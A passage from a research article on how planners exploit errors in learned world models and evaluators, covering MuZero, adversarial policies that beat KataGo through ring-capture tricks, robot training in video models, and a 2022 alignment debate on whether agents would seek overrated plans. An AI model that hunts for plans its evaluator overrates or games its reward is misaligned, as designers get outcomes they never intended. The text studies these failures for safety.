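| Cart Pole | Worked to some extent, but far below free search in the real simulator | Beat the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Beat the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Failed completely | Improved with more simulations, but did not beat the prior alone |

A prior makes tree search more efficient even in a perfect model, so the effect of removing it has to be compared with the effect in the real simulator. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, removing the prior hurt performance more in the learned model than in the simulator. If search without the prior were merely slow, more simulations should have closed the gap quickly, but they did not. In Breakout, removing the prior did not hurt performance more in the learned model, so the failure there may be due as much to a difficult search as to a faulty model.

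He and colleagues also looked at which sequences the search explored early in training on Cart Pole. With the prior, the search stayed closer to the agent's usual actions, and the model's value errors were smaller on the sequences it explored. This supports their explanation that the prior steers the search towards actions that the model predicts well.

The experiments measured the size of the errors but not their direction. Free search may fail because the model greatly overrates a few plans, or because errors in both directions cause it to rank the plans wrongly. Either would count as model exploitation, but only the first would produce plans that look excellent and then fail.

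### The policy prior as a safeguard

Hamrick and colleagues found the same dependence on the prior when they gave trained agents the real simulator. They replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the prior. Performance collapsed with any amount of search. In Sokoban, five steps of search were enough to try each action once. The agent then took the action with the highest value, and did much worse than by following the prior. Because the simulator was exact, only the value network could have caused these mistakes. The researchers conclude that it tends to misjudge actions that the agent rarely takes.

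The prior thus seems to protect MuZero from errors in both the world model and the evaluator by keeping the search near familiar behaviour. If so, a planner strong enough to search far from familiar behaviour would lose that protection. This is an inference, since none of these experiments gradually strengthened a planner until that happened and then measured the damage.

The search formula gives some reason to think that longer searches will exploit the model's errors. The bonus for an untried action grows with the square root of the number of simulations, so a long enough search eventually tries every action, however small its prior. If the model overrates an action, the resulting high average value attracts further simulations. MuZero rescales all values to between 0 and 1, which limits how far an overrated action can outweigh the prior, but the bonus from the prior also shrinks as an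 action collects visits. A low prior therefore delays the search from trying an unfamiliar action but doesn't permanently exclude it.

In one of Hamrick's experiments, agents trained on a few Minipacman mazes played in new ones, where their value and policy networks were less reliable. With the learned model, scores rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. With the real simulator, they began to fall only at 3,125 simulations. The researchers say the fall was gentler than under breadth-first search because the prior kept the search closer to the agent's usual behaviour. INTACT, the planner described earlier that starts from a learned guess at good actions, also did worse on one task when it searched for longer.

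In Go, however, a hundredfold longer search still made MuZero stronger. Go may be a favourable case because the agent trained on a vast number of games and the model was accurate over a wide range of positions. The long search may also have stayed mostly among moves with a reasonable probability under the prior.

By keeping the search near familiar behaviour, the safeguard also stops it from finding plans that are both very different and much better. In He's experiments, planning in the learned model improved on the prior far less than planning in the real simulator did. Developers who want an agent to find new solutions therefore have a reason to weaken the prior, even though this exposes the search to more of the model's errors. An agent that is still training can correct some of these errors by trying the overrated action and learning from the result. This is safe in Breakout, but it would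 be dangerous if the action did permanent harm.

### Is a model without observations harder to audit?

A person can compare a predicted image with what happens next, but MuZero's hidden states are lists of numbers with no fixed meaning. In the grid world with diagonal moves, even if an auditor could translate the hidden states into positions, an impossible move would not prove that the plan was bad, because the model's values could still be correct. The auditor would need to know the true values to tell harmful differences from harmless ones.

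A value-equivalent model like MuZero's could defeat some automatic checks. Tian's round-trip check infers the planned actions from the predicted states. If two different actions lead to the same future reward, the model may give them the same next hidden state, and the check couldn't tell which one was planned. No one appears to have tested this on MuZero.

Developers can make the hidden states readable with little loss in performance. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) trained MuZero with a decoder that turns hidden states back into observations. Changing how much weight training gave the decoder had no clear effect on playing strength in Go or Breakout. The decoded Go boards were clear at every setting, although at the lower weights some stones were misplaced in one kind of position. Hamrick and colleagues also trained a version of MuZero to reconstruct observations. Its model was slightly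 more accurate, and their overall findings did not change.

Predicting observations may even improve the agent. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker et al., 2021) added image reconstruction and two related training goals to MuZero. The additions improved its scores on unseen levels of 16 video games, but helped less when a robot arm had to perform new kinds of task. The main argument for leaving observations out is therefore that the model can be smaller and simpler. For many tasks, a developer could reasonably give that up to make the model easier to audit.

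An auditor can also test a model through its behaviour. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes attacks on models that predict the next move in a board game. In one, an adversary picks the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply from the model, which exposes gaps in its knowledge of the rules. An auditor can use this attack without knowing what the hidden states mean, but needs a reliable way to tell which moves are legal. To test MuZero's values, an auditor would need a similar way to tell which plans really work.

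Readable states would not reveal every dangerous error, because a planner can predict the future perfectly and still misjudge how good that future is. This happens in Go programs that plan with the exact rules of the game.

### Exact rules with a learned evaluator

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses the rules of Go to compute the position after each move, so its world model is exact. Like AlphaZero, it learns its policy and value networks by playing against itself and chooses moves by tree search. Any exploitable error must lie in these networks, which makes KataGo a good test of what happens when only the evaluator is wrong.

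Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo. The attacker played a great many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it could query KataGo's network to predict replies, but it could not see or change the network's weights. In the game, it could only place stones or pass.

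The attacker first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the outcome, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

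The researchers repeated the training against the repaired program and found a more serious flaw. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically predicts a win with more than 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training this attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and amateur players beat it easily. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

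An outside opponent found these flaws, so they are limited evidence about planners that exploit their own models. People had used KataGo widely since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited either flaw before. The attacks are strong evidence for premise 1, that even a superhuman evaluator can be badly wrong in some positions. They are weaker evidence for premise 2, because the attacker had to create the positions in which KataGo's search then chose overrated moves.

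A planner acting alone might still be worse off than KataGo playing itself. When a program plays itself, a position that the evaluator overrates for one side looks bad to the other side, which tries to avoid it. A robot searching for a high score in its own world model has no opponent to keep it out of overrated states.

### What the defences achieved

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the ring trick was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the updated program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two further defences. The first was nine rounds of training in which an attacker learned to beat the program and the program learned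 to beat the attacker. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

The table gives the win rates of attackers trained against each program. A visit is one pass of KataGo's tree search, like a simulation in MuZero.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
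|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | No search | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
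| Nine rounds of training, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Wherever researchers varied how much the victim searched, the same attacker won less often against more search, which is the opposite of what we would expect from premise 3. This is probably because KataGo's look-ahead is exact. A deeper search can reach the capture itself and use the rules to correct the evaluator's mistake. A planner with a learned world model has no such correction, because its predictions also become less reliable as it looks further ahead.

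Search was still an impractical defence for the original program. With 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, and it lost 72% of 50 games. Search worked much better when combined with the nine rounds of training, and 4,096 visits then almost stopped the separately trained attacker. But the attacker from the last round won 42% of games when its victim used 65,536 visits, after training with about a quarter of the victim's computing power.

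The defences worked well against attacks the program had already met but badly against new versions of them. Most of the successful new attacks still captured a ring, but its size or the arrangement of stones inside it was different. These differences hardly matter to a human player, who can learn the general rule from a few examples. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and the attacker uses a rule against repeating positions to revive a dead group. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but won less often against longer searches.

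The vision transformer's defeats show that convolutional networks are not the cause of the flaw. Tseng et al. suspect self-play is responsible. A program that plays only against copies of itself sees a narrow range of positions, and can learn a way of judging groups of stones that works in those positions but fails elsewhere. He et al. found a similar problem in MuZero, whose value estimates were least accurate for behaviour the agent rarely chose.

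Training on a far larger and more varied set of attacks might close the gap, but the main obstacle is the computing power needed to find them. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents a method called MADRID that needs less computing power. It doesn't train an attacker, and instead searches for varied situations in which an agent plays badly. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a population of different opponents, or letting the program keep learning while it is under attack.

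## Would a more accurate world model solve the problem?

Premise 4 is that world models and evaluators don't improve fast enough to offset stronger planning. KataGo's developers tried to keep up by training the program on attacks that had beaten it. Developers of world models can similarly execute the plans their planner prefers and train the model on the actual results. This has helped some systems but not others. Many failures also remain when predictions improve, because planners often fail for other reasons.

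### Training on what the planner finds

Agrawal and colleagues tried to close the gap between predicted and real distance that their gradient-based planner had produced in the maze experiment. They suspected two causes and tested a remedy for each. One was missing training data. The other was that the predictions may vary so erratically with small changes in the actions that the planner gets stuck on plans that only look good.

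Online world modelling tries to fill the gaps in the training data. It takes the start and goal of a recorded trajectory, has the planner find a plan between them, executes that plan in the simulator and trains the model on the states that actually followed. The model therefore learns from the planner's mistakes, but the method requires a simulator or a robot that can safely execute flawed plans.

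Adversarial world modelling tries to smooth out the erratic predictions and needs no simulator. For each recorded step, it finds the small changes to the state and action that most increase the model's error, then trains the model to predict the recorded next state anyway:

$$\min_\theta\;E\left[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a}\lVert f_\theta(z_t+\delta_z,\;a_t+\delta_a)-z_{t+1}\rVert^2\right]$$

$f_\theta$ is the world model, $z_t$ and $a_t$ are the recorded latent state and action, and $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ are changes with a fixed maximum size. The target stays the same even though the action has changed slightly. Training therefore makes the model less sensitive to small changes, but it adds no new information about the world.

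The table compares the results with those of CEM on the original model. The first four rows give success rates, and the last two give a similarity score out of 100. Each figure is an average over 50 test episodes, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After online modelling | After adversarial modelling | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
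| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |
| Rope | 18 | not tested | 39 | 39 |
| Granular | 74 | not tested | 79 | 80 |

Online modelling helped only on PointMaze. It did not narrow the gap between predicted and real distance, and on Push-T it left the predictions about as erratic as before. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data will not be enough to make gradient-based planning work. That may be too strong, since they used at most 6,000 planner-generated trajectories per task, and a longer effort might help. The right correction can also matter more than the amount of data. On Wall, Tian and colleagues more than doubled single-plan success by correcting mislabelled positions.

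Adversarial modelling improved results on all six tasks and narrowed the gap between predicted and real distance. It let the gradient-based planner match or beat CEM on most tasks in about a tenth of the time. It also raised LeWM's success rate with the same planner from 72% to 82% on Push-T and from 74% to 80% on Wall. But performance can drop sharply if the changes to the latent state are too large. The researchers suspect that large changes turn one state into another with a different meaning, so the model learns to ignore differences that matter.

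These results count against a simple version of premise 4, since developers can make a model harder to exploit without making the planner weaker. But they had to change how the model responds to small perturbations, because adding the planner's mistakes to its training data was mostly not enough.

### Robots that practise inside a video model

Many robots now use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Developers usually train these models to imitate human demonstrations. Improving them further by trial and error on real robots is slow and can damage equipment, so several teams do this training inside a world model that generates video.

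*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adapts a video generator with about five billion parameters into a world model for training a policy. The policy chooses a short sequence of movements, the generator produces the next few frames, and the process repeats. A separate classifier gives a reward if the task appears complete in the generated frames. Training then makes the policy more likely to repeat the movements from better-rewarded attempts.

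The generated video may show the gripper lifting an object that the real gripper would have missed, and the classifier will still reward the attempt. The policy then learns to repeat movements that work only in the video. It learns to exploit the model during training, even though it does no search when choosing actions.

False successes become more likely as the video gets longer, because the generator builds each new segment on its own earlier output. WoVR therefore starts some practice attempts from recorded keyframes near the point where the policy usually fails, such as just before a grasp. The generator then has to predict only a few segments before that point. WoVR also keeps the first real frame as a constant reference, which reduces drift in the scene.

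The researchers tested the system on four groups of simulated robot-arm tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. A policy trained on one demonstration per task succeeded in 40.5% of attempts on average, and practice in the world model raised this to 69.5%. The researchers trained the world model on 2,500 simulator trajectories per group. When they trained the policy directly on the same number, success reached only 44.6%. An imperfect model can therefore be very useful even when the policy has a chance to exploit it. Average success also rose on real robots, from 51% to 80% on one arm and from 16% to 29% on a less precise one, with three tasks per arm and 30 trials per task.

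Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, kept the same kind of video model but reduced the reward for unreliable video. They trained another network to estimate how far a generated segment departs from what would really happen, using recorded segments where the real outcome was available for comparison. Its score $H$ runs from 0 for a reliable segment to 1 for a badly wrong one. The reward $R$ then becomes

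$$\hat R=(1-\alpha H)\,R$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. On 50 segments that people had labelled, the score separated wrong segments from acceptable ones with an AUROC of 0.94. A standard measure of image quality scored 0.31, which is worse than guessing, so sharp and attractive video was no evidence of a correct prediction.

Average success across three groups of LIBERO tasks rose from 48.7% for the starting policy to 63.7%. Most of that gain came from practising in the model, since the same system without the penalty reached 60.9%. The penalty raised success by 8.0 points on the Spatial tasks and 2.6 on Object, but lowered it by 2.4 on Goal. A stronger penalty raised Goal to 66.2%, above the 64.0% reached without one. On a real humanoid robot, the full method succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 27 for the starting policy and 29 for Chen and colleagues' version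 of WoVR. These robot results are encouraging, but the sample is small.

Even after the penalty, a false success keeps at least 70% of its reward at the main setting of $\alpha=0.3$, while an attempt scored as a failure gets nothing. The training method also rescales rewards within each group of attempts, which cancels the penalty if only one attempt in the group earns a reward. The policy therefore learns to prefer reliable successes to doubtful ones, but it can still learn to prefer doubtful successes to failure.

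### Why a frozen model is the hard case

Chen and colleagues trained their world model once and then froze it while the policy improved. A model that is accurate for the original policy can become unreliable as training continues, because the policy moves away from the behaviour in the model's training data. Each update pushes the policy towards whatever the model rewards, including behaviour it rewards by mistake, and nothing in the process corrects those mistakes. The network that scores reliability is also frozen, so a policy could in principle learn to exploit its errors too.

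In one result that fits this description, success on the Object tasks without the penalty rose to 54.2% after 120 training steps, then fell to 49.6% after 200. With the penalty, it stayed between 52% and 53%. But success on the Spatial and Goal tasks was still rising at 200 steps without the penalty, so freezing the model does not always cause a decline within that time.

WoVR updates the world model partway through. The researchers first train the model on 1,500 trajectories from the original policy and let the policy practise in it. They then run the improved policy in the real environment (here, the LIBERO simulator) and retrain the model on 1,000 of the resulting trajectories before practice resumes. If the policy has learned to rely on false successes, those attempts fail in the new data, and the model can learn from them.

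Jiang and colleagues compared this with simply collecting more of the original data. The table gives average success on the Spatial and Object tasks.

| Trajectories used to train the world model | Keyframe starts | Policy's success |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 50.0% |
| 1,500 from the original policy | Yes | 75.8% |
| 2,500 from the original policy | Yes | 77.5% |
| 1,500 from the original policy, 1,000 from the improved one | No | 79.7% |
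| 1,500 from the original policy, 1,000 from the improved one | Yes | 82.5% |

An extra 1,000 trajectories from the original policy added 1.7 points, while the same number from the improved policy added 6.7. The training curves are consistent with this result. Success inside the model could keep rising while success in the real environment lagged, but the two agreed more closely after the update.

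Agrawal and colleagues gave their model the planner's own trajectories and saw little benefit. One possible explanation for the different results, which neither team tested, is that a trained policy tends to behave similarly in similar situations, so a limited number of trajectories may cover most of what it does. A gradient-based planner starts over on every problem and can find a different error each time. If this is right, feedback from execution will work better against policies than against planners that search widely.

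The two robot studies also leave open whether a reliability penalty would still help once developers update the model. Chen and colleagues expect the benefits of the two methods to add up but didn't test them together. Their results are hard to compare with those of Jiang and colleagues, because nearly the same frozen system reached 76.2% on the Object tasks in one study and 49.6% in the other.

As with MuZero, the agent has to try a behaviour that the model overrates before training can correct the model. In practice, the model's errors about actions with irreversible effects therefore remain uncorrected until developers find another source of evidence.

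### Can developers predict where a model will fail?

If developers knew where a model was wrong, they could collect data there before a planner exploited the error. Hansen and Wang (2026) argue in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* that this is largely possible. They use "hallucination" for predictions that look plausible but depart from reality, and attribute it mainly to gaps in the training data.

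Researchers trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and kept ten more tasks for testing. They describe three kinds of hallucination. The model may misperceive the current scene, for example by redrawing an unfamiliar maze with the walls of one from its training data. It may generate a typical continuation regardless of the agent's actions. Or the predicted scene may gradually become impossible, as when a ball in the game Pong jumps back into play after a point.

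Three signals can warn of prediction errors without labelled examples. The first measures how much a predicted state changes when it is turned into an image and encoded again. The second measures how much the prediction shifts during the last steps of generating it. The third measures how much predictions of the same state disagree when they are generated from several random starting points. Hansen and Wang divide each signal by the typical amount of motion in the task, because busy scenes raise all three. On 9,000 recorded sequences that the model had not trained on, each signal's rank correlation with the actual prediction error was about 0.80 in absolute value.

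This is good evidence that developers can predict errors on ordinary behaviour. It is weaker evidence that they can do so on plans that an optimiser has selected, because none of the 9,000 sequences came from a planner searching for a high score. The novelty scores that Tian and colleagues tried on such plans did little better than guessing. Hansen and Wang's signals might do better, but a planner could also favour errors that the signals miss, since those are at least as easy to select as the errors they catch.

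The researchers also used a warning signal to collect data. The agent imagined several possible trajectories, executed the one with the highest predicted hallucination and trained on the result. The table shows the results on the ten new tasks after fine-tuning on 50 trajectories per task from different sources. Prediction quality is the improvement in decibels over repeating the last frame. The planning score runs from 0 to 1, and an agent acting at random scores 0.118.

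| Data used for fine-tuning | Prediction quality | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Trajectories with high predicted hallucination | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Targeted collection did nearly as well as the expert and human data, without needing an expert. But "preventable" is a strong word for this result, since the planning score was only 0.390 even with the combined data.

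The table also shows that more accurate predictions don't always lead to better plans. Fine-tuning on random actions made the predictions much more accurate but lowered the planning score. Expert data gave slightly worse predictions than targeted data but better plans. Hansen and Wang explain that a planner trying to complete a task visits a narrow range of states, so accuracy there matters more than accuracy elsewhere. With only three episodes per task, some of these differences may be due to chance. The pattern is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which the evaluator with the smaller average error led to worse choices.

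Hansen and Wang blame gaps in data coverage, while Agrawal and colleagues doubt that coverage explains their planner's failures. Both can be right, since gaps in coverage may cause most errors on typical sequences while a gradient-based planner finds small irregularities in the model that remain even where data is plentiful.

### How much would a perfect model help?

To measure the most that better prediction could achieve, researchers can let the planner use the real simulator as its world model. Alrasheed and colleagues did this on 16 simulated robot-arm tasks. They first measured how far ahead a learned model could guide a planner. At points along an expert demonstration, the model predicted the results of the expert's next five steps and of 100 random alternatives, and the evaluator compared each predicted path with a later frame of the demonstration. They call the guidance reliable if,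 on average, the expert's actions outrank at least 90% of the alternatives.

When the model predicted five steps ahead, the guidance was reliable for targets up to five or ten steps away, depending on the image encoder. All of the tasks take more steps than that. Enlarging the predictor from 3.75 million to 305.5 million parameters improved its predictions but left the range at ten steps. Predicting all the way to the target extended the range to at least 20 steps, the farthest distance in that test.

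The 81-fold result applies only to sequences of five imagined steps. The researchers didn't compare predictor sizes on longer sequences because even the smallest predictor ranked the expert first almost every time, leaving little room for improvement. The experiment shows that a larger predictor can't compensate for a planner that looks too few steps ahead, but not that accuracy is unimportant when the planner looks far enough.

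Even with exact predictions, planning can fail when the target is further away than the planner looks ahead. Alrasheed and colleagues ran a planner in the simulator itself, so every prediction was exact, and gave it targets from an expert's run of the same task. The planner always looked five steps ahead. It succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps away, but in only 41% when the target was 20 steps away.

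*IMWM* describes a similar test on Two-Room and Cube. The researchers replaced LeWM's predictions with the simulator's but kept the same evaluator and search budget. The table includes both studies.

| Test | Learned model | Real simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 87.7% | 85.5% |
| Cube | 66.2% | 76.8% |
| 16 robot-arm tasks, target 5 steps away, planner looks 5 ahead | 76% | 92% |
| 16 robot-arm tasks, target 20 steps away, planner looks 5 ahead | 40% | 41% |
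| 8 of these tasks, target 20 steps away, planner looks 5 ahead | 17% | 4% |
| 8 of these tasks, target 20 steps away, planner looks 20 ahead | 37% | 55% |

Planning with the simulator, which predicts perfectly, improved results by 11 to 18 points over the learned model in three tests and did not improve them in the other three. On the robot-arm tasks, it helped only when the planner looked ahead as far as the target. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the planner with the simulator measured distance using true positions, while the planner with the learned model compared encoded images. That difference may explain why the simulator did worse in one test.

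On Cube, exact prediction removed about a third of the failures, but better guidance for the search removed far more. The *IMWM* planner starts from the actions in a similar demonstration and scores actions higher if they resemble demonstrated ones. With the learned model, it succeeded in 94.7% of Cube episodes and 99.2% of Two-Room episodes.

Alrasheed and colleagues found much the same when they used a world model to choose among eight action sequences proposed by a vision-language-action policy. Success on the 16 tasks rose from 65% to 77%. On the seven tasks where the policy left room for improvement, choosing with the learned model achieved 82% of the gain from choosing with the real simulator. When a good policy limits the options, a moderately accurate model may be enough to get most of the benefit.

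### Prediction, evaluator and search

A more accurate world model fixes only the failures caused by mispredicting what a plan will do. A planner can also fail because the evaluator wrongly scores a correctly predicted outcome, or because the search never tries a good plan.

Two tests described earlier can together identify the cause. Rescoring the candidates on their real outcomes, as Zhang and Li did, separates errors in the model from errors in the evaluator. Comparing the candidates with a known solution, as Jia and colleagues did, shows whether the search caused the failure.

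The evaluator mainly caused the drop from 92% to 41% in the simulator. The planner scored each plan by how close it came to a target that was out of reach in five steps, so useful and useless plans often received similar scores. On three tasks where the planner with the learned model had always failed, it still failed in all 60 episodes when the search was ten times larger.

*IMWM* attributes most of its failures to the search. With exact predictions, 86 of 87 failed episodes on Two-Room and 127 of 139 on Cube had no successful candidate in either of the recorded searches. The evaluator could still have contributed to these failures, because a distance score that penalises a necessary detour can steer CEM away from good plans before it finds them. Checking whether a known solution would have scored best would help to distinguish problems with the search from problems with the evaluator.

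The causes also differ in how dangerous they are. If predictions and scores are accurate but the planner fails to find a good plan, its best candidate will score poorly, and the agent can stop or ask for help. A wrong prediction or score, however, can make a bad plan look excellent. So although search failures explain much of the poor performance of current planners, they are weak evidence about the danger that premise 5 describes.

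As planners get better at finding good plans, fewer of their failures will come from search, and a larger share will come from prediction and evaluation. A finding that accuracy hardly matters for today's planners may therefore not hold for stronger ones.

### Are models gaining on planners?

Premise 4 compares how fast world models and planners improve, so a single improvement in a model can't show whether the premise is true. Researchers would have to pair several generations of world model with planners of several strengths on the same tasks and execute the chosen plans. For each model, they could find the search budget at which real results peak. World models would be improving faster than planners if that budget grew faster than the budgets developers actually use. The test would also need different kinds of optimiser, since a model whose flaws CEM doesn't exploit may still be exploited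 by a gradient-based planner.

How fast world models must improve depends on the kind of errors they make. If the danger comes from rare adversarial plans that the planner always chooses when it samples them, as with the mostly exact evaluator, those plans must become rarer in proportion to the number of plans scored. If a planner scores ten times as many plans, the adversarial ones must be ten times rarer to keep the same low risk.

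When errors are milder, a modest improvement in the model can offset a search several hundred times larger. In the earlier example based on the formula from Yano and colleagues, wrong answers caught up with right ones at about 7 candidates. Halving the difference in standard deviations would move that point to about 3,000.

None of the studies described here measures whether planners or their world models are improving faster. Alrasheed and colleagues varied the size of the predictor and the size of the search, but in separate experiments. Jia and colleagues showed that accuracy matters by making a model worse, but they kept the planner the same. Agrawal and colleagues improved the model against planners that already existed. The WoVR experiment comes closer, because the policy and the model took turns improving, but it covers only one update. KataGo went through nine rounds against its attackers,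 and new attackers could still win at the end. But KataGo plans with the exact rules of the game, so those rounds tested its evaluator rather than a learned world model.

The evidence for premise 4 is strongest where developers freeze the model and keep optimising against it. Where an agent can safely execute its plans and learn from the results, models have sometimes kept up with the planner over the short periods tested. But if the concern is rare disasters, an average success rate is a poor measure of whether the model is keeping up. Most of these experiments run between 50 and a few hundred episodes per condition, and even 300 episodes without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 1%.

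## Would a more capable agent seek out its own errors or avoid them?

The planners in the experiments so far don't know what they are exploiting. A more capable agent might know where its evaluator and world model fail, and could use that knowledge to either find or avoid overrated plans. In 2022, a group of AI alignment researchers debated which to expect, and much of the debate was about what such an agent would be trying to achieve.

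### Turner's argument

Alex Turner criticised a design in which one part of an AI system proposes plans, another part rates them, and developers build the proposer to get the highest possible ratings. He compared the proposer to a son whose mother wants him to take school seriously, but makes him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. The son then has a reason to look for behaviour that she would wrongly approve of. He would have no such reason if he cared about working hard, because fooling his mother doesn't get any work done.

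An agent built to maximise the rating of its plans would look for plans that are overrated, even without tampering with anything. This would be true even if the rating were a fixed mathematical function, such as how highly Albert Einstein would rate the plan after thinking about it for a while. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so the evaluator would have to avoid serious overestimates across an enormous range of plans, including the most misleading ones. Turner thought this was an extreme form of the optimizer's curse. He was about 95% confident that developers would not manage to train an evaluator that was secure against an equally intelligent plan proposer, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator was somewhat smarter. He expected much less trouble if the agent could choose among only a few simple actions.

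Turner thinks an agent that cared about results would avoid searching all possible plans for the highest rating, because it would realise that such a search tends to turn up misleading plans. He said that he usually considers at most three plans himself, and that most of the planning happens in the habits of thought that suggest them.

One of Turner's correspondents imagined that the hard-working son reads some popular neuroscience, decides that brain surgery would cure his distractibility, and asks a friend to operate. The son chooses this plan because his world model overrates it. Turner agreed that this could happen, and said only that the son would not be looking for such errors. He thus accepted that an agent with good goals can still fall into ordinary model exploitation.

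### The replies

Several critics answered that any useful planner has to score plans somehow. Paul Christiano argued that if planning proves effective and developers can't be persuaded to give it up, someone will have to find a safe way to get its benefits. Steven Byrnes thought it almost true by definition that people do what they feel motivated to do, so they too have something like an evaluator. He thought the danger came from simple evaluators that never improve, score plans only by their consequences, and have to score a vast number of unfamiliar ones. Wei Dai pointed out that an agent that rules out most plans still chooses among the rest and may be fooled by one of them, just as people consider few plans yet fairly often invent or join cults.

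Turner replied that he had no objection to planning or to scoring plans. After talking with Byrnes, he clarified that he meant agents for which a high rating is the main or only goal. A person whose only aim is to find the plan they would rate as most fun is such an agent, but a person who thinks of five ways to spend the day and picks the one that sounds most fun is not. The planners in the earlier experiments fit this definition, but they cannot study the evaluator to fool it.

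Rohin Shah argued that an agent able to reflect on its own evaluator might avoid errors under either design. He used Turner's example of an AI meant to make diamonds. Suppose the AI cares about diamonds and finds a cheaper process that leaves some impurities. Across fleets of factories, even a 0.001% saving is worthwhile, so the AI has to work out how impure a diamond can be before it stops being a diamond. As it looks for savings, it keeps testing the limits of its own concept of a diamond, much as a proposer tests the limits of an evaluator. Shah thought that an agent built to maximise ratings could be just as careful about what its ratings meant.

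Charles Foster, who defended Turner's view, replied that an AI that wants diamonds would treat the doubt as a reason for caution and look for savings that didn't raise it. An agent that wants high ratings would have no such reason, and if it found that the evaluator was too optimistic about some outcomes, it would study the evaluator to exploit this. Foster conceded that an agent unable to reflect can't be said to work against itself, because it has no standpoint from which its ratings could be mistaken.

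Shah's broadest objection was that giving the agent a goal directly doesn't remove its conflict with the designer. Suppose developers reward the AI for making diamonds, but also reward it by mistake when it holds a picture of diamonds up to the camera. The AI may come to care about pictures, and it would not be fooling itself when it produced them, but the designers would be no better off. To prevent this, they would have to judge the AI's behaviour correctly throughout training, as they would to build a reliable evaluator. Turner answered that values can be imperfect and still lead to good results, because the agent is not searching for flaws in them. Shah replied that if the values are wrong, the agent will pursue the wrong things with all its ability.

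Foster and Shah ended up agreeing that developers could make either design safer if they understood the reasons behind an AI's plans, and that it was not obvious which design was more promising. Foster still leaned towards giving the agent the goal directly. Shah said that if forced to choose he would use an evaluator, mainly because developers don't fully know in advance what they want. Turner had strongly disagreed with Shah's first comment. Turner and Byrnes attributed their own apparent disagreement to unclear wording. Nobody in the debate had experiments that could settle the matter.

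### Which errors would an agent want to correct?

Most of this debate was about evaluators, but a distinction Foster made helps extend it to world models. Rating a plan can involve predicting what will happen and then scoring the prediction. An agent could therefore want either a high rating for its plan or a high score for what actually happens. The table shows what each kind of agent would have reason to do about overrated plans.

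| What the agent wants | Plans overrated because the world model is wrong | Plans overrated because the evaluator scores outcomes wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| A high rating for the plan | Seek them | Seek them |
| A high score for the real outcome | Avoid them | Seek them |
| The outcome the designers intended | Avoid them | Avoid them |

A planner that uses the cross-entropy method searches for plans that are rated highly. By contrast, an agent trained on the scores its actions actually earn has an incentive to improve its world model, because a plan based on a false prediction won't earn the predicted score. But it has no incentive to improve its evaluator, and a more accurate world model will help it predict which outcomes the evaluator overrates. A more capable agent could therefore exploit errors in its world model less and errors in its evaluator more.

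Incentives don't determine what training will produce. In a related discussion, one participant described how an agent with learned parts like MuZero's might acquire a habit of looking for plans that its value network overrates. Suppose it stumbles on one every 100 training steps, and human feedback takes 50 steps to correct the network. For those 50 steps, training rewards the habit of trying strange plans. The correction then changes the value network, but the habit only goes unrewarded until the agent finds another overrated plan. Foster replied that training constantly rewards habits that lead to good results, so a habit that is rewarded only now and then should lose influence. Which of them is right probably depends on how often the agent finds new errors and how quickly the feedback arrives.

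### Useless plans and dangerous plans

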